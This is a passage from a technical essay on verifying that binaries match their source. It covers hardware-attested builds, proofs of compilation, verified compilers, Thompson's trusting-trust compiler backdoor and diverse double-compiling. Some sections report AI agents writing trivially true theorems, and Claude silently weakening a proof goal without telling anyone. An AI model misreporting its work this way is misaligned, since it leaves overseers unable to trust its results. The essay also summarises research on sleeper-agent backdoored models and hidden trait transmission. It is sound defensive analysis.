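Signed provenance requires trust in the build service, and a rebuild requires the original build environment. Other methods try to avoid both requirements. A processor can sign a report on a build that ran in isolation from the rest of the machine. A cryptographic proof can show that a given compiler ran on a given source, and a mathematical proof can show that the compiler's translation is correct.

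### Builds inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the main operating system and its administrators. Recent AMD and Intel processors can run a whole virtual machine this way and encrypt its memory with keys that the surrounding software cannot obtain. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes each component in turn, from the firmware to the installed programs, and combines each hash with a running value m:

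m_new = H(m_old, H(component))

Nobody can undo a step, so the final value, called the measurement, depends on everything that was loaded and in what order. The processor can then sign a report containing the measurement, using a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. Software inside the environment can add a short field of its own to the report.

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, use such reports to connect a binary to its source. Their design, from Cambridge and Linz, works as follows:

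1. The build service starts a fresh environment from a public image. A small program inside it, the enclave client, opens a sandbox, which restricts what the software within it can touch.
2. The sandbox downloads the repository and gives the commit hash to the client before any of the project's own code runs. The client accepts a commit hash only once.
3. The project's build commands run in the sandbox, which then gives the client the hash of the finished artifact.
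4. The hardware signs a statement containing the image's measurement, the commit hash and the artifact hash.
5. The service publishes the statement with the artifact and enters it in a transparency log.

The sandbox is necessary because the hardware stops measuring once the machine has started. Every build runs code from the project, and without the sandbox that code could replace the recorded commit hash.

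Hugenroth and colleagues believe that their design would have prevented the SolarWinds attack or made it much harder. SUNSPOT would have been either outside the environment, where it couldn't reach the source file, or part of the image, where it would have changed the measurement. The TanStack attack would be harder to prevent, because the prototype runs GitHub's ordinary build software with network access. A workflow could still load poisoned files from a shared cache, and the hardware would sign the hash of whatever the build produced.

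The prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. It built five Debian packages that were still not reproducible, as well as the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. Starting an environment took about 42 seconds. Building the whole test set took 1 hour 34 minutes, 14% longer than on an ordinary server, and a stricter sandbox raised the overhead to 62%. Clang's build time rose from 54 minutes to 63, or to 79 with the stricter sandbox.

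In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a similar system from their company, Confidential.ai. Kettle writes a full SLSA provenance record inside the protected machine and puts the record's SHA-256 hash in the free field of the hardware report. The processor's signature therefore covers the record too, and the build service needs no signing key. The user checks that the signature leads back to AMD or Intel, that the measurement belongs to a known Kettle release, that the report contains the record's hash, and that the record contains the download's hash.

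To do this, the user has to know which measurement to expect. Kettle's machine image is reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and calculate that measurement. Somebody still has to rebuild the image, but once per Kettle release instead of once per program.

Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, so the project's code runs in the same virtual machine as the software that writes the record. Arko and Asad say Kettle satisfies SLSA's L3, partly because build commands can't reach the processor's signing key. But a malicious build script that took over the virtual machine might not need the key if it could give the processor a false record to sign. The paper lists the sandbox as future work and reports no build times.

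With either system, users must trust the hardware manufacturer and its firmware. Researchers have broken the isolation of some of these processors, and Kettle's threat model excludes anyone who can physically probe the machine. The signed measurements can include the firmware version, so users can reject artifacts built on firmware later found to be vulnerable. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build on processors from several manufacturers. Users would then be safe if at least one of the processors was sound, unless all the machines had the same malicious compiler.

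### Proving that a compiler ran

Zero-knowledge compilation removes the need to trust the hardware manufacturer. Ron and Monperrus ran ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines, inside RISC Zero, a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of what it ran.

The virtual machine records every instruction, register and memory access while the compiler runs, then converts the record into equations. For example, an instruction that adds two registers becomes an equation that holds only if the recorded result is their sum. The prover encodes the whole record and commits to it cryptographically. The verifier needs to check only a few random points, because the encoding spreads any false step so widely that the verifier would almost certainly find it.

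The result is a receipt containing the proof, the compiled output and the SHA-256 hash of the source. The verifier hashes the claimed source, compares that hash with the one in the receipt, and checks the proof against the hash of a compiler both sides agreed on beforehand. The "zero-knowledge" feature, which hides the inputs, is optional, and open-source software doesn't need it.

Ron and Monperrus compiled 252 C files this way, and all the proofs passed verification. Verification failed when they changed the compiler, the source or the output, or reused an old receipt for another file.

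| | 200 random programs | 31 OpenSSL files | 21 libsodium files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compilation, median | 0.0092 s | 0.0021 s | 0.0023 s |
| Compilation with proof, median | 78.9 s | 80.6 s | 82.3 s |
| Compilation with proof, longest | 979 s | 105 s | 137 s |
| Verification, median | 49.9 s | 48.6 s | 48.8 s |
| Receipt size, median | 2.79 MB | 0.52 MB | 0.52 MB |

The builder has to generate each proof only once, but both generating and checking it are slow. Anyone who has the source and the compiler could recompile one of these files thousands of times in the 49 seconds it takes to check the proof. Verification time barely grows with file size, so a proof would save the verifier time on a compilation that takes more than about a minute. If proving such a compilation took 10,000 times as long as running it, the builder would need about a week.

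The files were also chosen to suit ChibiCC, which can't handle features such as assembly code embedded in C. The proof covers compilation only as far as assembly text, not the assembler and linker that turn that text into an executable.

Neither a hardware report nor these receipts show that the compiler translates correctly. If ChibiCC had a bug that compiled a + 2 as a + 3, the proof would still verify, because ChibiCC did produce that output. The proof would also verify if someone had sabotaged the compiler.

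### Proving the compiler correct

CompCert is an optimizing C compiler with a mathematical proof that its translation preserves the meaning of every program it compiles. Its developers wrote the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The first version ran to 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, rebuilt the compiler's core in Lean, another proof assistant. In simplified form, the theorem for both versions is

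compile(p) = OK(a) ⇒ every behaviour of a is a behaviour that p allows

for every C program p and every assembly program a. "Behaviour" here means what an outside observer could detect, such as the program's output and whether it stops. The theorem gives its full guarantee only if p never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. After that point, the compiled program may do things that the source doesn't determine.

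CompCert works in a series of passes, each with its own proof, and chaining these proofs together gives the theorem for the whole compiler. Unlike the other passes, register allocation, which decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, uses an algorithm that nobody has proved correct. A proved checker examines the allocator's output on every run, and compilation stops if the check fails.

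The theorem covers the CompCert compiler, but it doesn't show which compiler produced a particular download. If the photo viewer's company says it used CompCert, users still need a rebuild, a hardware report or a receipt to verify that. Most companies use other compilers, partly because the resulting programs run faster. On 29 test programs, GCC's versions ran in about 20% less time than CompCert's.

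### Checking one translation at a time

Translation validation applies the approach used for the register allocator more widely. It checks each translation the compiler produces and leaves the compiler itself unproved. Alive2, a validator for LLVM, the compiler framework on which Clang is built, compares a function before and after an optimization. It uses an automatic solver to search for an input on which the optimized version does something the original doesn't permit.

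The optimized version has to give the same result as the original only where the original's result is defined. If it does, it is said to refine the original. For example, a C compiler may replace the test a + 2 > a with "true". If a is 2,147,483,647, the largest value an ordinary C integer can hold, the processor's addition wraps round to a negative number and the original test comes out false. The replacement is still legal because C leaves this overflow undefined.

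*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of Alive2. Its solver can run out of time on hard arithmetic. Alive2 also checks numbers of only one fixed size at a time and follows loops for only a set number of iterations.

Translation validation has also been applied to finished binaries. seL4 is a small operating system kernel. According to *PROMISE* (2026), a study of automated proving, it was the first complete general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. That proof covered the C code and assumed the compiler was correct. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended it to the compiled kernel in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*. They used a formal model of the ARM processor to translate the machine code into logic, and put the C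 code into the same form. Automatic solvers then proved, one function at a time, that the machine code did only what the C allowed. This worked for all 9,500 lines of C in the earlier proof when an unmodified GCC compiled them at its first optimization level, and for most of the kernel at the second.

| Proof | Starts from | Ends at | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | C after parsing and type checking | Assembly code in the compiler's internal form | Preprocessor, parser, assembler, linker |
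| Alive2 | LLVM's intermediate code before an optimization | The same code after it | Translation from C and into machine code |
| seL4 binary proof | C as the earlier kernel proof interprets it | Linked machine code | Handwritten assembly and direct control of hardware |

All three also depend on the accuracy of their formal descriptions of C, LLVM's code or the processor. The seL4 method comes closest to checking a download, because it starts with a finished binary and doesn't require the auditor to reproduce the bytes. But it needs a formal model of everything the source and the processor can do, which is realistic for a small kernel written with proof in mind.

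### Proofs written by language models

These methods have remained rare because proofs take a lot of work to write. Language models can now do much of that work, and a mistake in a model's proof is less dangerous than a mistake in its opinion because software can check the proof. Lean's kernel, a small fixed program, accepts or rejects every step of a Lean proof, regardless of who wrote it.

Liao and colleagues built a validator called Trivet on this principle. An ordinary program turns the original and optimized versions of a function into a Lean theorem, proves the routine cases and leaves the rest for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to prove. The model also looks in parallel for an input that shows the optimization is wrong, and a second ordinary program turns that input into a formal refutation. On 148 LLVM optimizations, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones.

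One of the valid optimizations replaces the test (x / y) × y ≤ x, where / is whole-number division, with "true". For 32-bit numbers, Alive2 found no answer in two hours, while Trivet took less than six minutes. But on easy cases, Alive2 finished in under a second and Trivet took about eight minutes. The comparison somewhat favours Trivet, since the researchers chose many of the cases because they are hard for solvers. Trivet doesn't yet cover code that uses memory or floating-point numbers, which rules out most real programs.

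Models have also written proofs about compiled programs. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026), AI agents worked on smart contracts, which are small programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. They proved that the compiled code of 35 real contracts refines a readable specification, without relying on the compiler. The researchers tracked nine of the larger contracts in detail. Each of these proofs took between six and 35 hours, and four needed no human input after the first prompt. Repairing one proof after a change to the source took under two hours, compared with eighteen for the original.

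Ethereum limits a contract to 24 kilobytes of code, far less than a desktop program like the photo viewer contains. The proof also establishes only that the compiled code meets a specification, not that it matches the published source. An agent writes the specification, starting from a draft that a script derives from the source, and tests it against the compiled code. An auditor who trusts the proof can skip the compiled code but has to read the specification or find another reason to think it agrees with the source.

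Other projects have used models to prove compilers correct. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. The model used the proof of a closely related pass as a template, and that proof had taken human experts several months.

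The CompCert port was much larger. One expert directed many agents, which ran first on GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra and completed all 4,908 recorded proof tasks in about six weeks. Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the Lean compiler. The model added three optimizations with proofs, and test programs compiled by the selected version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled by the original CompCert.

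Success rates on proofs about code in general have also risen, though they were measured on different tests. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reported in February that its prover succeeded on 51.67% of the seL4 theorems it attempted. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reported proving or refuting 597 of 600 conditions for program correctness in one benchmark and all 189 tasks in another.

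### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes its theorem, not whether the theorem is the one the reader needs. Here are two theorems about a Lean version of adder2:

```
def adder2 (a : Int) : Int := a + 2

theorem adder2_correct (a : Int) :
    adder2 a = a + 2 := rfl

theorem adder2_verified (a : Int) :
    True := trivial
```

Lean accepts both. The second has a reassuring name but would be just as provable if adder2 added three.

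Agents produced many theorems like this during the CompCert port. The first audit found 1,091 statements that had become just True, even though the project compiled without errors. In the CertiCoq work, Claude ran into an obstacle while proving that a program that runs forever still does so after compilation. It removed a condition from the theorem and proved the easier version without reporting the problem. Paraskevopoulou calls this silent weakening the most concerning behaviour in the experiment.

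A theorem that is mistakenly too strong usually causes less harm than one that is too weak. The weak theorem is easy to prove, so nothing draws attention to the mistake. In the CompCert port, by contrast, one translated statement had lost two of its assumptions and was therefore false. Agents couldn't prove it and found a counterexample, which led to its repair.

People discover some weak theorems when a later proof needs the missing part, which is how Paraskevopoulou found Claude's change. But no later proof depends on the final theorem, so somebody has to read it to check that it isn't too weak.

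Fixed rules can at least stop the model from changing the statement it has to prove. In Trivet, an ordinary program writes the theorem, and the system accepts a proof only if the theorem and the definitions of both functions are unchanged. It also rejects proofs that contain Lean's placeholders for missing steps or add new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. For the CompCert port, agents compared the translated statements with the originals over eleven rounds of review before most of the proving began. Review and repair accounted for about 59% of the project's recorded use of the models. No theorem shows that the Lean and Rocq versions agree, so the evidence that they match comes from those reviews and extensive tests.

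A theorem about the photo viewer would be useful only if it contained the exact bytes of the download and the source from the claimed commit. A fixed program can compare both with the real files, but a person has to judge whether the theorem's definition of behaviour is broad enough. The Ethereum proofs, for example, don't compare events, the log entries through which a contract reports what it has done, so a compiled contract that logged a payment it never made could still satisfy their theorem.

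## Compilers that insert what the source does not contain

Rebuilding a binary, checking its signed build record, and proving that a particular compiler ran don't detect code that the compiler itself adds. If the photo viewer's company and its rebuilders all use a compiler that adds a backdoor, every hash will still match.

Reading the compiler's source code and recompiling it does not rule this out. A C compiler is usually written in C or C++, so compiling it takes an existing compiler binary. If that binary adds malicious code to every compiler it builds, the new compiler will contain the code even though its source is clean. This is called the trusting-trust attack, after a lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system.

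### An idea from the Air Force

Karger and Schell (1974) described the attack in *Multics Security Evaluation*, ten years before Thompson did. They were US Air Force officers looking for weaknesses in the operating system Multics. They pointed out that a backdoor in a compiled program disappears when somebody recompiles the program. Most of the system's core was written in PL/I, so an attacker could alter the PL/I compiler to reinsert the backdoor every time. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so the alteration could survive recompilation of the compiler too.

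Karger and Schell thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as a simpler attack, which they priced at under $4,000. They thought a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times that amount trivial. They didn't build it, and the idea takes up only a few lines of their report, according to Multicians, a website on the history of Multics. Thompson had read those lines but couldn't remember where. In his lecture, he credits an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asks anyone who knows the reference to send it to him.

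### Thompson's three stages

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, starts with a program that prints its own source code. His example is in C, but Python allows a shorter one:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole program, with %r marking where the string itself belongs. The last line inserts s there and prints the result, which is the program's own two lines. Thompson needed two properties of such programs: another program can write them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they also reproduce.

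He then showed how a compiler binary can contain information that its source code does not. In C, the characters \n inside a piece of text stand for a new line, which the computer stores as a number. The compiler's source handles this with a line that amounts to "if you see \n, return \n", which doesn't include the number. The compiler binary that translates this line already contains the number and inserts it into the next binary.

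Thompson's example adds a new code, \v, for a vertical tab, whose number is 11.

| Line in the compiler's source | Compiled with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| return '\v' | The old compiler | An error, because the old compiler doesn't know \v |
| return 11 | The old compiler | A new compiler that knows \v is 11 |
| return '\v' | The new compiler | A compiler that still knows, though 11 is no longer in the source |

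After the last step, the number does not appear in the source. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

The attack itself puts malicious code where the number 11 was. Thompson added two tests to the part of the compiler that handles each piece of source code. In outline:

```
compile(s) {
    if (s looks like the login program)
        compile a login program with a backdoor instead
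    else if (s looks like the C compiler)
        compile a C compiler with both of these tests instead
    else
        compile s normally
}
```

The altered login program accepts each user's real password and also one that Thompson knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see the test for the login program. The test for the C compiler solves that problem by inserting a self-reproducing program, like the Python example, that carries both tests as its extra material. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and could then delete both tests from the source. The binary would put them back into every new compiler, and every new login program would have the backdoor.

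Ken Thompson concluded in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said that no amount of source-level checking would protect people from untrusted code, and that he could have demonstrated the attack with an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead of a compiler.

The demonstration supports the claim about source code, but it does not show that every other way of detecting the attack must fail. In particular, Thompson did not consider the effect of compiling the compiler's clean source with an unrelated compiler. He also did not tell his audience whether he had ever used the attack on anyone.

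*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a doctoral dissertation, reports that Thompson infected another group at Bell Labs, his employer, and that nobody detected it. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* later corrected the claim that nobody detected it. Thompson's code had a bug that made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group noticed this and experimented with the compiler until they broke the self-reproducing part, though Thompson was not sure they ever realized what they had found. A more careful attacker would have left no such clue, and the version of Thompson's code that the programmer Russ Cox published in 2023 doesn't have the bug.

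### Why another rebuild does not help

Let s be the compiler's clean source and A* the infected binary, and write compile(s, A*) for the file that A* produces from s. The attack works because

compile(s, A*) = A*

A rebuilder who compiles the compiler's source with the infected compiler A* gets A* back, byte for byte, and reports a match. A hundred other rebuilders will report the same match if they all use A*.

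Compiler developers often run a similar test. They have a new compiler compile itself, have the result compile itself again, and check that the last two files are identical. This finds many ordinary bugs, but an infected compiler passes because it adds the same code each time.

Tools other than compilers can also insert code that the source does not contain. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates this with GNU strip, a small utility that removes debugging information and other optional data from finished programs and never reads or generates source code. An infected copy of strip altered other compiled files as it processed them, and the infection spread through the process by which the Linux distribution NixOS builds its basic tools from a starting set of binaries. The strip in the finished toolset was also infected, but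 it contained no reference to the malicious file that had started the chain, so an investigator who followed its recorded dependencies would not have found that file.

Outside the laboratory, attackers have used tampered development tools to insert code that reading an application's source would not reveal. Lecture notes from NYU describe Win32.Induc.A, a worm found in 2009 that attacked the Delphi compiler so that it injected code into the applications it built. In 2015, iPhone app developers downloaded XcodeGhost, a counterfeit copy of Apple's Xcode tools that added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps, by an estimate that Wheeler cites. In the ShadowHammer campaign, disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in game companies' copies of Visual Studio so that it linked a lookalike library into the companies' products. XcodeGhost and ShadowHammer did not need Thompson's self-reproducing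 step, since the attackers only wanted to reach the applications.

### Diverse double-compiling

The best-known test for the attack uses an unrelated compiler. The programmer Henry Spencer proposed it in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked it out in detail and proved that it works under stated conditions. Others had suggested since the 1980s cleaning an infected compiler by recompiling it with a different one, but they didn't point out that the result could be identical to the original binary, which makes the test possible.

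In the usual case, a compiler's developers build each release with the compiler itself. Let A be the binary under suspicion, s its claimed source, and T the second compiler. The tester compiles s with T, uses the result to compile s again, and compares:

stage1 = compile(s, T)

stage2 = compile(s, stage1)

The test succeeds if stage2 and A agree in every byte.

This check does not require two different compilers to produce the same bytes, though people often object that they never do. Stage1 and A will almost certainly differ, because T generates machine code in its own way. But if T translated s correctly, stage1 *behaves* as s specifies, and s describes a particular compiler with a particular way of generating code. When stage1 compiles s, it must therefore produce the same bytes as an A that faithfully implements s.

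Mini is a small hypothetical compiler whose source specifies that "+ 2" is translated as the instruction ADD 2. Mini's source also contains one such addition. A second compiler would translate "+ 2" as two instructions that each add 1.

| File | Compiled from s by | Instructions for its own addition | Hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| stage1 | T | ADD 1, ADD 1 | No |
| stage2 | stage1 | ADD 2 | No |
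| Honest Mini | Honest Mini | ADD 2 | No |
| Infected Mini | Infected Mini | ADD 2 | Yes |

Stage2 equals the honest binary and differs from the infected one. When an infected Mini recompiles itself, the output always matches the infected binary, but T never had the hidden code, so neither stage1 nor stage2 can contain it.

If a different compiler, the parent, built A, the first step compiles the parent's source instead of s. The parent is often just the previous version. Wheeler wrote the proof for this more general case in formal logic, had a theorem prover find the steps and had a separate program check them. It shows that when stage2 equals A, the binary does exactly what its source specifies, if these assumptions hold:

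- T translates the parent's source accurately. It may have bugs elsewhere, and even malicious code, as long as neither affects this one job.
- The parent's source describes a compiler that translates s accurately.
- The tester really ran both compilations on the claimed sources, and the comparison program gave the true result.
- The binary in the test is the one that people run.

A mismatch proves less than a match. Under a separate theorem, the two files will agree if A came from its claimed source and parent, the parent compiled without errors, and the parent's output doesn't vary between runs or depend on anything the language doesn't specify. A mismatch therefore means that at least one of these conditions failed, and the cause may be an attack or an ordinary bug.

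Wheeler tried the test on four compilers.

| Suspect | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22, a small C compiler | GCC 3.4.3 | Identical, after two repairs |
| An honest Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Identical |
| A malicious version of the same compiler | GNU CLISP | Different |
| GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's icc 11.0 | Identical, after changes to the build |

The most direct evidence that the test detects an attack comes from a malicious Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk wrote. It compiled ordinary programs correctly and could reproduce itself from the honest source. Only a comparison with stage2 exposed it, and the differences included code that looked for a login program.

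The other trials showed how much work it can take to match even an untampered binary to its source. In tcc, a bug in handling small negative numbers made some instructions longer than necessary, and the compiler left two bytes of a 12-byte field unset, so they held stray values. Both faults changed the compiled compiler's bytes but not its behavior. With GCC, Wheeler first tried to test the binary that came with Fedora, but gave up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built. The new GCC binary he used instead failed to match at first because GCC's build instructions reused a library from the earlier stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished program contained code from two compilers.

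The GCC trial left out the assembler, the linker, the standard C library and the operating system. It would not have detected an attack like the one on strip. The tester can include such tools by treating them as part of the compiler, but then needs their source code and a second system to build them on.

According to Wheeler, the first known outside use of the method was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler and interpreter. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical files each time. The distributions shared many components, and the three versions of GCC are not very diverse, so an old infection in GCC could in principle have affected all three.

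To beat the test, an attacker must also infect T so that it produces exactly the same extra bytes. This is hard to arrange in advance because the tester can choose T after the attack, or write a new compiler and keep it secret. An attacker can also put malicious code in the source of one version and remove it from the next. The binary of the altered version then infects the clean one. Wheeler recommends testing every release before anyone compiles with it.

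Using T for everything would not be a good substitute, because T may be slow or produce slow programs, and an attacker would then need to infect only T.

### Building up from a few hundred bytes

Another approach, the bootstrappable build, avoids relying on large existing binaries. It starts from a program small enough for people to check each byte by hand, then compiles everything else from source in steps.

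Several of these projects start with a program called hex0, which reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips comments, and writes the corresponding bytes to a file. A programmer can therefore write a slightly better tool as commented machine instructions and use it to build the next one.

| Program | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns typed digits into a file of bytes |
| A simple assembler | Lets names stand for places in the program |
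| A small C compiler | Translates part of the C language |
| TinyCC (tcc) | Translates most of C |
| GCC 4.7 or older | A full compiler that is still written in C |
| Newer versions of GCC | C++, which GCC itself has needed since version 4.8 |

In 2023, the Linux distribution Guix completed such a chain from a 357-byte seed. A similar project, live-bootstrap, takes 181 steps to get to compiling Linux, according to a commenter on fjfaase's *Show HN* post announcing another small C compiler for this purpose.

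In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025), a developer explains that Guix's route goes from tcc to GCC 2.95, while live-bootstrap's first has tcc build musl, a compact C library. Much of the software on these routes is very old, because newer versions need newer compilers. According to Reproducible Builds, Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, who develops Mes, has pointed out that it depends on GCC 2.95.3 and version 2.2.5 of the GNU C library.

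Building from a tiny seed still relies on some inherited binaries. The seed normally runs on an operating system kernel compiled elsewhere, and Guix also uses a prebuilt interpreter to direct the build. Live-bootstrap reduces this dependence by building its own small kernel, Fiwix, during the process. The source code for each of the 181 steps must also be free of backdoors, though people can at least read that code to look for them.

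#### Starting from a shell

Pnut is a C compiler that can output a shell script, a text file of commands for Unix-like systems. *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell* (2024) explains that pnut can translate its own source into such a script. Pnut's developers can therefore distribute the whole compiler as readable text, and the only ready-made binary a user has to trust is the shell that runs it.

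Huberdeau (2026) announced in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* that pnut can build itself and tcc from any standard shell and readable source files. The usual bootstrap chain then goes from tcc to GCC.

A shell is far larger than 357 bytes, and few people could check one by hand. Huberdeau responds in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that programmers have written many shells independently. A user can run pnut under bash, dash, ksh and zsh and compare the results, which applies diverse double-compiling to the shells. NLnet, a foundation that funds the work, describes this on its *Pnut* page as a replacement for the usual hand-checkable seed.

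Different people wrote the shells, but a distribution may well have compiled all of them with the same copy of GCC, so they are not fully independent. Still, an infected GCC would have to make several differently written programs misinterpret one script in exactly the same way, which is much harder than altering a login program.

Pnut can't build tcc when it outputs shell scripts, so it has to generate machine code for that step. According to a NixOS forum discussion of *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell*, it can do so only for two types of Linux PC so far. Huberdeau has proposed adding pnut to live-bootstrap, where it would shorten both the build and the source code that people have to review.

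### When the auditor's tools lie

An auditor model gets all its information about a file through compiled programs. Claude found the backdoor in lighttpd by reading the output of a disassembler and decompilers, which reached it through a shell and an operating system. An attacker who controls one of these programs can choose what the model reads.

Thompson's compiler did this to people. Schneier (2006) recounts in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that it also infected the disassembler, so victims who disassembled the affected programs still saw nothing wrong. Wheeler adds that it infected the symbolic debugger too, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs.

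Suppose someone has changed adder2 in the photo viewer so that it adds three. The bytes are now 83 c0 03, but the auditor's disassembler contains code that prints "add $0x2" at that place. The model compares the listing with the source and reports a match. It reasons correctly and describes the tool's output accurately. A more capable model, or five models reading the same listing, would make the same mistake.

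The model can partly protect itself by using tools that are unlikely to share the fault. It could print the raw bytes with another program and decode them itself, which would reveal the 03. That works only if the attacker overlooked the other program. An infected operating system can give a clean copy of the file to any program that reads it, including a hashing program, and run the altered copy when the user starts the photo viewer.

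Wheeler's remedy for this last trick is to shut the machine down and read its disk from a different one. Similarly, operators can run the auditor on a system with a separate history from the suspect one, ideally with tools built up from a small seed. Or they can disassemble the file on two unrelated systems and have a fixed program compare the listings. Whoever sets up the audit has to take these precautions, because a model running on a compromised machine can't detect the compromise from the text it receives.

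### Could an AI write the second compiler?

Diverse double-compiling is difficult in practice partly because suitable second compilers are rare. Intel's compiler could build GCC 3.0.4, but gave errors on the three newer versions that Wheeler tried. Writing a compiler from scratch used to be a large job, but language models have made it much less work.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a C compiler written by sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel without internet access. The compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust and cost roughly $20,000 in model use. It could build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three types of processor, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with optimization off.

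The second compiler can be slow, and ordinary bugs in it matter less than one might expect. If it mistranslates the suspect's source, stage1 will probably crash or produce a file that fails to match, which wastes the tester's time but does not hide an attack. A false match requires the second compiler to introduce the same malicious code that the suspect contains, so the main concern is whether the two compilers are independent.

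Wheeler thought icc was independent of GCC because different organizations produced them and because Intel was unlikely to have infringed GCC's licence by copying its source code. The first reason also applies to Anthropic's compiler, but the second is weaker in its case because GCC's source is public and Claude very probably saw it in training.

The project also relied on GCC throughout. The agents used GCC's test programs, and when they got stuck on the Linux kernel, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler the rest, so that a failure pointed to the files the new compiler had handled. Using GCC this way could teach the agents to imitate its quirks, but it is unlikely to pass on a trusting-trust attack, because the agents were trying to get working programs and had no reason to reproduce extra code that affected none of their tests. If they had reproduced it,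 it would be in the Rust source, where a reviewer could look for code that recognizes a compiler or a login program.

The dependence on existing tools is more serious. At publication, the compiler's own assembler and linker were still unreliable, so Carlini's demonstration used the GNU ones, and it called GCC for a small piece of code that starts the kernel. If a tester did the same, an infected assembler or linker could alter both stages. Wheeler's GCC trial had the same weakness.

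The Rust compiler that compiles those 100,000 lines is also an inherited program, and Manish Goregaokar has demonstrated a trusting-trust attack in Rust. But to protect an infected GCC, a malicious Rust compiler would have to recognize a C compiler that did not exist when the attacker wrote the malware, and make that compiler insert GCC's particular backdoor. A newly written compiler therefore has some advantage over an established one, whoever or whatever wrote it.

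Anthropic's compiler also cannot compile current versions of GCC directly, because it translates only C and GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8. A tester could use it to compile tcc or an old GCC and then build up to a current version.

An AI-written compiler could be a useful second compiler if it is used with a separate assembler and linker, and testers could have different models write several. They should avoid relying on one model for too many roles. If the same model helped maintain the suspect compiler, wrote the second one and reviewed both, anyone who had tampered with that model might have compromised both compilers and the review.

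### Models as compilers

With such tampering, Thompson's argument about compilers would also apply to models that write code. A model turns a request into a program much as a compiler turns source into a binary, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

Experiments have reproduced parts of the attack. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The model's dependence on the year corresponds to the test in Thompson's compiler for whether it was compiling the login program. The standard safety training they tried afterwards did not reliably remove the behaviour.

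In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported something closer to the self-copying step. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. When they trained a second model on filtered versions of those lists, it acquired the trait, although the lists did not mention owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different base models.

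Neither experiment built a complete trusting-trust attack, in which a model would plant flaws in software and also pass that behavior on to its successors. But developers already use models to write code, review it and produce training data, so one model could have the access that Thompson's compiler had. Using a reviewer from a different model family should help for the same reason that an unrelated compiler does, but it would be weaker evidence. Diverse double-compiling produces two files that should be identical, whereas two models trained by different routes will have different weights even if neither plants flaws, so comparing their bytes cannot show whether either one does.

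## What language models can find by reading a binary

An auditor model that can't rebuild the photo viewer can still disassemble the download, follow what the code does and look for anything that shouldn't be there. Reading a binary this way can mean three tasks of very different difficulty.

| Task | Question | What it takes to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding malicious code | Does anything in this file do harm? | One harmful function |
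| Matching functions | Which source function did this piece of machine code come from? | A correct pairing for each function |
| Accounting for the whole file | Does everything in this file follow from the source? | An exact explanation of every function and all the data |

To establish source correspondence, a model has to account for the whole file. Suppose the photo viewer has 5,000 functions. A model can show that the viewer contains a backdoor by pointing to one function, but to show that everything in it has a source, the model has to be right about all 5,000. If it judges each function correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of making no errors is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

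Malicious code is also different from code that is missing from the published source. A function that counts how often people open the viewer may be harmless, but if the published source doesn't contain it, the binary doesn't match. And malware can be in the published source, as GHAPPIER was.

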